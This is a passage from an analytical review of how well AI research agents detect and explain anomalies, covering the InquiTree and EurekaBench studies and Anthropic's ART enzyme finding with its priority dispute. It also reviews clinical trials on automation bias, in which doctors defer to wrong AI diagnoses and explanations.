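| The agent formed a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent gathered a result and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after a result refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Agents therefore often formed a hypothesis from the evidence, which is the first half of abduction, but didn't test it. In the three areas with something hidden to find, 63% of traces contained untested hypotheses.

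The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. A trace counts the same whether the agent ignored one result or all of them. If an agent gathers 22 results and has only a 5% chance of overlooking each one, the chance that it overlooks at least one is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%.

Some of the ignored evidence probably didn't matter either. The rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in the areas where the agent follows a known procedure, including the tasks on which agents did best, and was 60% in the areas with something hidden to find. Agents thus ignored evidence less often where it mattered more, because they had to infer something from it, although Ríos-García and colleagues argue that agents reason in the same way whatever the task demands.

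The 26% needs similar care. It is a share of all traces, including any in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Calculating how often a refutation led to a revision would require dividing by the number of traces that contained a refutation.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the traces, which raises doubts about the labels' accuracy. On 25 traces, two human experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with Claude on 95.7%. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and an expert had revised Claude's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading. Claude was also one of the three models under audit, so it sometimes labelled its own work and may have been more generous to it. Repeating the labelling with a model from another company would be an easy way to check.

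The annotator could also label only what an agent wrote down. The researchers sampled only runs with ReAct, a scaffold in which the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in one stream of text. An agent that considered a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it. LUCA's researchers avoided this problem by calculating what each experiment implied, which let them trace much of the failure to agents' inability to predict what each fault would produce.

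### Whether a better scaffold would help

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the habits come from the model and that better scaffolds can't repair them. They measured each model's reasoning ability with separate written questions in every area, then fitted a statistical model of success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the area and difficulty of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

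But they compared only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the language model calls tools, so their result can't show that scaffolds in general make little difference. When Bi and colleagues compared very different scaffolds on computer faults, the best simple scaffold beat the best hand-built agent by 14 to 24 percentage points with the same model.

A second experiment gave agents much more help than a scaffold normally would. The researchers replayed part of an earlier run, including its tool calls, and a new agent took over from there. On the task of training a program to predict the properties of materials, replaying just one or two steps of a successful run raised the success rate. On the ion, spectra and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they took over one or two steps before the end, when the earlier agent had presumably done most of the reasoning. So a good start wasn't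 enough on these tasks, and each agent still had to interpret the later results itself.

Agents also had trouble repeating their successes on the hidden-structure tasks. On the ion and spectra tasks, the probability that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. This mostly follows from the agents solving such tasks about half the time or less. An agent with a 55% chance of success each time would succeed five times in a row in only 5% of cases (0.55⁵).

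The audit is good evidence that these three models often left hypotheses untested, but weak evidence about the models now in use. In ACED, which tested newer models on repairs, agents that had run a working fix nearly always recommended it. Nobody has yet published the same labels for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether newer models leave hypotheses untested as often as the older ones did.

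### False results planted among true ones

An agent must notice that a result is odd before it can revise a hypothesis because of it. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents notice by giving them false experimental results without warning. It is one of the few studies of research agents that measure detection.

Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into something like a text adventure game. The agent sees the research question and proposes a subtopic, then a study. If the proposal is close enough to something in the paper, the program describes the study the scientists ran and its result. If not, the program gives increasingly direct hints. After each result, the agent chooses whether to repeat the study, explore another subtopic or draw its conclusions.

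The program can replace a true result with a plausible false one that contradicts the paper. The experimenter sets how often this happens, in steps of 10%. Cui counted a false result as detected if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

Agents generally asked for more repeats when the program planted more false results, but they still missed many of them, and could miss more than half. Cui also showed the models each false result in isolation and asked whether it was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time. Cui concludes that long investigations make this already weak ability worse because the agent is focused on keeping its account coherent.

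The two percentages aren't comparable. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question at random will be right half the time, but an agent in the game has three choices and no reason to repeat half of its studies. Suppose an agent sees 80 true results and 20 false ones, and repeats 4 of the true and 6 of the false. It catches only 30% of the false results, but it repeats them at six times the rate of true ones (5%). An agent choosing by coin flip would repeat half of each, so the agent in this example is much better than chance at telling true results from false ones, even though it misses most of the errors.

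Cui's agents did show this kind of discrimination, since they repeated true studies far less often than false ones. But they usually trusted what they were told, so such an agent will often miss a bad measurement that a researcher relies on it to catch.

Some of the planted results may have been impossible to catch. If a study reports that silencing a group of brain cells made mice less fearful when it actually made them more fearful, the result alone doesn't reveal the error. The agent would need a conflicting result or some knowledge of the field. A careful scientist might repeat the study if a lot depended on it, but wouldn't necessarily suspect the result was false. The test would be more informative if it separated false results that conflicted with earlier evidence from those that didn't.

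The agent can also ask for a repeat without saying whether it suspects a faulty instrument, a mistake in the analysis or a wrong hypothesis, so InquiTree measures whether the agent detects an anomaly but not whether the agent can explain it.

Missing a false result lowered the agent's score for its conclusions. The scoring multiplies the quality of each conclusion by the share of the necessary results that the agent saw in their true form. If a conclusion depends on three results and the agent saw a false version of one, a perfectly worded conclusion earns two-thirds of the credit. The best score was 0.295, from GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 0.272 at its highest. Scores were low partly because no agent explored more than about 35% of the subtopics.

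All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended. Cui takes this as a sign that part of their apparent skill is memory. If so, models should also find it easier to spot a false version of a result they have read about, and the detection rate on new research could be lower than in this test. But the test used only 30 papers, so a few unusually hard ones among the newer papers could produce the same difference.

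### Predicting well and explaining less

Newer models do much better science than the ones in these two studies, but experts who read their work still found untested assumptions. Geng and colleagues included such a review in EurekaBench. In that benchmark, the mechanisms GPT-6 Astra proposed predicted almost as well as those of human scientists but supported far fewer insights. The problems cover physics, neuroscience, chemistry, geophysics and computer science. Each agent is given the puzzling observation at the start, so the test measures only explanation.

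The gap also appeared in other agents. Across all seven, each agent's mechanisms supported between 24% and 42% of the 306 insights experts had listed. Geng and colleagues write that agents "rarely" support meaningful insights, but "rarely" is too strong a word for Claude Fable 5.1's result of 42%.

Astra's mechanisms broke basic scientific constraints less often than the other agents'. The other agents' mechanisms failed at least one judge's check on 15 to 17 of the 26 problems. When the researchers gave no credit for a mechanism that failed, however well it predicted, the best combined score among the agents was Fable's 29.8%, compared with 63.7% for the humans. The humans' mechanisms passed every check, but this is less impressive because experts who knew those mechanisms helped write the checks.

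The experts read the experiment logs of Fable and Astra on neuroscience and plasma physics problems and described four kinds of failure.

- **Unjustified starting choices:** in a problem about how an animal navigates, the agent chose which nerve cells to treat as the output without establishing that they belonged to the relevant circuit.
- **Fitting instead of explaining:** in a problem about zigzag movements during foraging, the agent adjusted the strength of the connections between nerve cells until the model gave the right response, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism.
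- **Leaving a doubt unresolved:** while simulating a fusion reactor, Fable recognised that one of its results might be an artifact of the calculation, but it didn't change the setting that would have shown whether it was.
- **Stopping at the observation:** in the same reactor problem, Astra saw that the plasma responded to differences in temperature and density, but didn't explore whether a different kind of turbulence would improve performance.

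Fable's doubt about the reactor is a clear case of detecting a possible anomaly and failing to explain it. Fable had a candidate cause and could have tested that cause in the simulator it was already using. OPERA's physicists spent months on a harder version of the same problem. The experts chose their examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often each kind of failure occurred. The experts also found good decisions, such as rejecting mechanisms that the evidence contradicted.

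Fable did better when told what to look for. On one neuroscience problem and the reactor problem, the researchers added a general instruction that a good mechanism should be useful for future exploration as well as accurate. The part of Fable's score that came from insights rose by 10.0 and 7.9 percentage points, respectively. When they gave it the list of insight questions, that part rose by 32.5 and 15.8 points. So at least some of the shortfall came from agents aiming at the wrong goal, though two problems are too few to say how much. A scientist facing a new puzzle couldn't supply such a list, because nobody yet knows what the explanation will reveal.

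The agents' insight scores are probably too high. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run further simulations to work out a mechanism's consequences. When they had to rely on the agent's submission alone, Fable's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so the judges had drawn out nearly half of the credited insights themselves. Geng and colleagues also suspect that the judges sometimes accepted confident statements too readily. Their fusion specialist thought Fable's work on the reactor was the best of the submissions they reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

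Kosmos, a research agent made by Edison Scientific, shows a similar difference within single reports. It spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, then writes a report. In *Kosmos*, Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports. They judged 85.5% of the statements about data analysis to be accurate and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the evidence into an interpretation.

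This result supports the idea that agents are better at establishing what the data show than at explaining them, but less strongly than it first appears to. An interpretation inherits any mistakes in the statements it rests on. If it depends on one analysis and one claim from the literature, and errors in the two are unrelated, both will be right only about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). The percentages also imply that only 19 statements were interpretive, 11 of them accurate, so the result is compatible with a true rate of 70%. To find out how often Kosmos misinterprets good evidence, the scientists would have had to check interpretations whose supporting statements were all correct.

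### A repeating pattern beside a known enzyme

In September 2026, agents at Anthropic detected an anomaly in real biological data that the company believed nobody had noticed before. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company had formed a biology research group that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries that begin with a scientist noticing something odd. Its main example was CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an unusual repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria and which later became the basis of a method of editing genes.

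The company's scientists asked Claude to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents using Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside the enzymes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

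One of the 19 concerned a virus that infects bacteria. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had a similar layout and looked for earlier papers on it. The system consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic called it ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

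*An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the neighbouring protein, and that the system's function was unknown. Anthropic therefore claimed a detection but not an explanation, which in Duede and Friedman's terms means that the agents revealed a gap without bridging it.

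The detection is interesting because nobody had told the agents to look for repeats. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own account of the research, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that the usual programs for searching DNA databases sort sequences by features that someone chose beforehand. An oddity outside those features goes unnoticed unless a person happens to look at the sequence, and no one has time to look at billions of sequences. An agent that reads the DNA directly could notice such an oddity, much as Bell Burnell noticed the scruff on her chart.

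Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the virus copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these molecules made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them for something. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, as the RNAs from CRISPR's repeats direct its cutting enzyme to a particular stretch of DNA.

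That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence doesn't yet distinguish it from others. Constantin reports that the team had not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs. The RNAs might have a function unrelated to the enzyme. A more direct test would be to alter one of the repeats and check whether the enzyme's products change to match. Anthropic's paper appeared on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), published five days later, still described the function as unknown.

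Several biologists objected that the agents had done the easier part. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that one biologist wrote in a post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The post spread widely, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly supported it. According to the magazine, researchers would normally go on to work out what the enzyme does and then find a way to make it do something useful. Recul quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who says most of the work lies between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more favourable and called the finding intriguing enough to investigate further.

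Both reactions are compatible with the evidence. The history of CRISPR suggests that noticing odd repeats can lead to something important, but Anthropic chose that example after its importance was known. Plenty of odd sequences presumably turn out to be dull. The ART case shows that a current model can notice an unexpected pattern in raw data and check it against the literature. It can't show how often a model does so, because nobody knows how many equally striking patterns the agents passed over, and a company is more likely to announce a search that found something. To estimate a rate, biologists would need to follow up all 19 reports and search part of the same database themselves for anomalies the agents missed.

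The case also provides little evidence about whether agents explain anomalies correctly. There is no accepted account of what ART does, so any explanation Claude offered could not be checked against one.

### The claim that someone had already found it

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had been first. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), citing a *New York Times* interview, reports that Mestre had worked on the system for four years, that his team had often used Claude in this research, and that he suspected the discovery had drawn on their work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports him saying that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and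 that the new finding matched it.

Mestre later gave CNN a fuller account, which Recul summarises. He had kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and he described the two results as "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment. Because Mestre's work is unpublished, other scientists can't yet compare the two results.

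If Mestre is right about the match, Claude was not the first to notice the pattern. That wouldn't make the detection wrong, and two groups finding the same repeats would be further evidence that they are real. It would matter much more if the model had learned of the pattern from earlier work, because the agents would then have recalled an anomaly instead of detecting one. Written tests have the same problem when a model has already read the case.

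Anthropic's evidence doesn't settle whether prior exposure explains the finding. Yoon and colleagues examined the session records, which show the agent reading the DNA and remarking on the repeats. They also traced the behaviour to particular signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that the model registered the repeats. But the same signals would presumably have responded in a model that had already read about the system, since it would have been given the same DNA. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training data certainly contained nothing from Mestre's team. If that model also picked out the repeats, prior exposure would not be needed to explain the finding. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might be weaker in other ways or might not look at the same stretch of DNA.

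The dispute over human direction is about what happened before and after the agent's search. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes to search and had 19 reports to choose from at the end. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, said that such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise may have made a valuable find more likely, and it would have helped them recognise which report deserved laboratory time. But Anthropic says no person pointed the agent to the repeats, and the session records are the best evidence for that. Outside scientists could check this claim by reading the complete records, including those of the sessions that found nothing.

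## What people do with a confident wrong explanation

Anthropic's biologists could test Claude's report in a laboratory before relying on it. A doctor with a full waiting room, or an engineer whose website is down, has less time to check an AI system's explanation. A correct alarm may also make a wrong explanation more convincing. Suppose a system flags a shadow on a chest X-ray and attributes it to pneumonia. The doctor sees the shadow too, so she trusts the diagnosis more and stops looking for other causes, such as heart failure.

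Each step of this argument could fail. The correct alarm might not affect the doctor's trust. The doctor might trust the system to find shadows but not to explain them, or might tentatively accept pneumonia as the explanation and keep looking.

People tend to follow machines too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have missed problems that a system failed to flag and have acted on its wrong advice.

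No trial in this section separately varies whether the alarm is correct and whether the stated cause is correct. Most start with a patient who is already ill, so the AI system's diagnosis is the stated cause and there is no alarm to vary. (These researchers usually use "explanation" to mean the reasoning, heatmap or list of sources that supports the diagnosis.) Researchers can't test every combination, because a false alarm has no true cause to name. But they could show all participants the same real anomaly and the same wrong cause from an AI system. The system would also detect the anomaly for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and a colleague would point it out to the rest. If people accepted the wrong cause more often when the system had detected the anomaly, their trust in the alarm would have carried over to the stated cause.

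### Trust built by correct answers

The nearest evidence on how trust builds up comes from a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had made. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

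Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These drops are very large, but every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions first, and the study can't show how much that early accuracy contributed to their deference. The ratings also measure suspicion rather than identify a cause. Trust may have carried over from earlier ratings to later ones, but that is a smaller step than trusting an explanation because the detection was correct.

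### A right diagnosis with wrong reasoning

A few studies compare the correctness of a diagnosis with the correctness of the reasoning behind it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no reasoning, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

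The researchers then sorted the cases by whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were right. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, counting only the first diagnosis on the list of five.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's reasoning | Little or no reasoning shown | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
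| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning gave the right diagnosis about as often when that reasoning was wrong as when it was right. Wrong reasoning evidently didn't lead them to reject a correct diagnosis. But they may not have believed the reasoning, since a radiologist who recognised the disease unaided would also have agreed with GPT-4. The researchers also didn't assign wrong reasoning at random, so the cases GPT-4 reasoned badly about may differ from the others in difficulty.

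Other experiments suggest that bad reasoning often doesn't lower people's trust in a system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which most participants who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people judged health claims before and after an AI system gave its verdict. The verdict changed their beliefs as much with a bad explanation as with none, and the quality of the explanation mattered much less than whether they received any AI advice.

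*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, reports the finding closest to the worry about alarms. The researchers scored each explanation for correctness and compared the upper half with the lower half. When the advice was wrong but its written explanation scored in the upper half, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation. Accurate statements may therefore make a wrong conclusion more believable, as an accurate alarm might.

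### Physicians who receive wrong advice

The most direct test of whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the errors as clinically significant and says about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

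Three physicians graded the answers, including the evidence cited for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

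These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases with no planted errors. If the errors had no effect on those cases, accuracy for the leading diagnosis fell by about 29 points on the other three. The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but every physician had access to AI advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Every physician had also taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't stop flawed advice from lowering accuracy.

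A second trial suggests when doctors accept an AI system's wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

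In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported CORA kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 (35%).

The researchers did not control whether a source seemed supportive, so this comparison doesn't prove that citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who already doubted the first answer may have read the sources more generously. It was also reasonable to take citations into account, because on the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the citations made the remaining wrong answers harder to reject.

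### Fluent reasoning and highlighted images

A 2023 trial in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians could detect an AI model's bad diagnosis by seeing what the model had relied on. The 457 participants, all hospital doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was making each patient short of breath. Without AI help, they were 73.0% accurate. They then saw AI predictions, some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over.

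Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a biased model's heatmap that highlights bones, which reveal a patient's age but not whether the lungs are infected. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clinician who sees a heatmap still has to know what the highlighted area means and why it's the wrong area for the model to use.

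In most later studies, showing people a model's reasons did little to help them catch its mistakes. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heatmaps added less than a percentage point. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants shown a wrong prediction were right about a third of the time, both before and after they saw the reasons for it.

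Fluent prose can make matters worse for people who know little about the subject. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, of which the AI classifier had classified ten correctly. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

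| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

GPT-4V had to explain a prediction the classifier had already made. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded plausible. The researchers note that GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

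Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong predictions barely changed these doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much no matter how often they deferred to it. Medical students relied on the AI system more than the doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise matters.

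Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when they saw a prediction without any explanation. The data show an 8.1-point advantage over written explanations, which could be due to chance. The radiologists in Spitzer's study, by contrast, gained most from step-by-step reasoning, which raised their accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI. Some of that gain came from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. When the researchers kept only cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured it. So reasoning may help specialists spot mistakes, but the evidence is mixed.

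An explanation that people find less helpful may even be safer. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people found one type of machine-generated explanation less helpful than explanations written by humans, but performed best with it. The researchers suggest that the explanation's flaws made people check the answer more carefully.

### Whether stated confidence is a useful warning

Doctors could protect themselves if a model expressed less confidence whenever it was wrong. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence are right. But calibration alone doesn't help doctors decide which diagnoses to question. A model that is right in 75% of cases and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

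These trials mainly measured whether people followed advice, so they are poor evidence on whether models are more confident in correct diagnoses than in wrong ones. Results from other tasks are discouraging. In LUCA, the simulation of diseased organisms, models often failed to answer "undetermined" when the evidence could not distinguish between two faults. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers to general questions, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers better when the explanations were reworded to reflect the model's internal confidence. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty more accurately.

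Low confidence may also warn people that their answer is wrong, but how well it does so seems to depend on expertise. When the primary care doctors in Xu's study read written explanations, their confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). When lay people received wrong AI advice, written explanations weakened the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

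### Committing to a diagnosis first

The simplest remedy is to have people reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which users often followed wrong suggestions unless the software forced them to stop and think. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order and found that primary care doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. With written explanations, the share of doctors they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher.

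But Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI system was right. A doctor who couldn't diagnose the few cases that the system got wrong would count as deferential even without following its advice, so the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Once both groups had seen the same information, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

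*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether 70 doctors did better when they saw analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own answers. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the AI analysis first. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. But the researchers planted no errors, and seeing good advice early should help, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is better when the advice is wrong.

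It also revealed a problem with letting the doctor go first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI system's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI system had. GPT-4 seems to have been copying from the doctor's answer. That could be dangerous, because people find it hard to doubt a mistake when a machine's answer matches it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI system's estimate matched a pathologist's mistake, the pathologist held to it more firmly. An obvious precaution is to have the model finish its analysis before it is given the doctor's.

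### Showing rival causes and contrary evidence

Spitzer and colleagues found that giving radiologists a list of possible diagnoses did not keep them considering alternatives, though in theory it should. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses from GPT-4 were only 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, a difference well within chance. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they also followed it more often than the other groups did. That first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in this format, and in three of those seven the right diagnosis was further down the list.

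Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. This is van Fraassen's bad lot problem again, except that a machine supplies the lot and a person chooses from it. The comparison is uncertain because there were few wrong cases. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists from a language model significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians. Biased answers greatly reduced that benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

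A better display might show which findings contradict each diagnosis. Everett's system did something similar in a table that listed every diagnosis the doctor or GPT-4 had proposed, with short notes on the evidence for and against each. The table may have contributed to the improvement over ordinary resources, but both AI groups had it, so the trial can't isolate its effect. The table also didn't include what future result would refute the leading diagnosis. For the X-ray with a shadow, a display might list which blood test or further scan would separate pneumonia from heart failure. A fair trial would add only that information to the same wrong diagnosis and measure how many doctors changed their minds.

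### Letting the system decline to answer

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as saying that a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a system that goes further and withholds some answers altogether. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with the same three conditions as in Jabbour's earlier trial. One group saw all the system's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions the system withheld, nearly all of which were wrong. The table covers only those predictions.

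| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the unnecessary treatment they caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Predictions about the other diseases were still visible and may also have distracted them.

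The system in the trial was also unrealistically good at withholding wrong predictions, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong one and only a few right ones. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones and withhold more right ones. However, among clinicians who had used such tools before, accuracy returned to its level without AI. That group was small and differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that practice helps.

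### Ignoring good advice

Following wrong advice can do harm, but so can rejecting advice that would have helped. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians with access missed most of the possible benefit, either because they rejected good suggestions or because they didn't know how to get them.

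In the CORA trial, physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. They adopted its answer in 110 of them and could have corrected the other 61 mistakes by doing the same. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer 17 times. Ignoring good advice therefore led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice. These counts don't account for how serious each mistake was, such as whether a physician missed a cancer or a rash.

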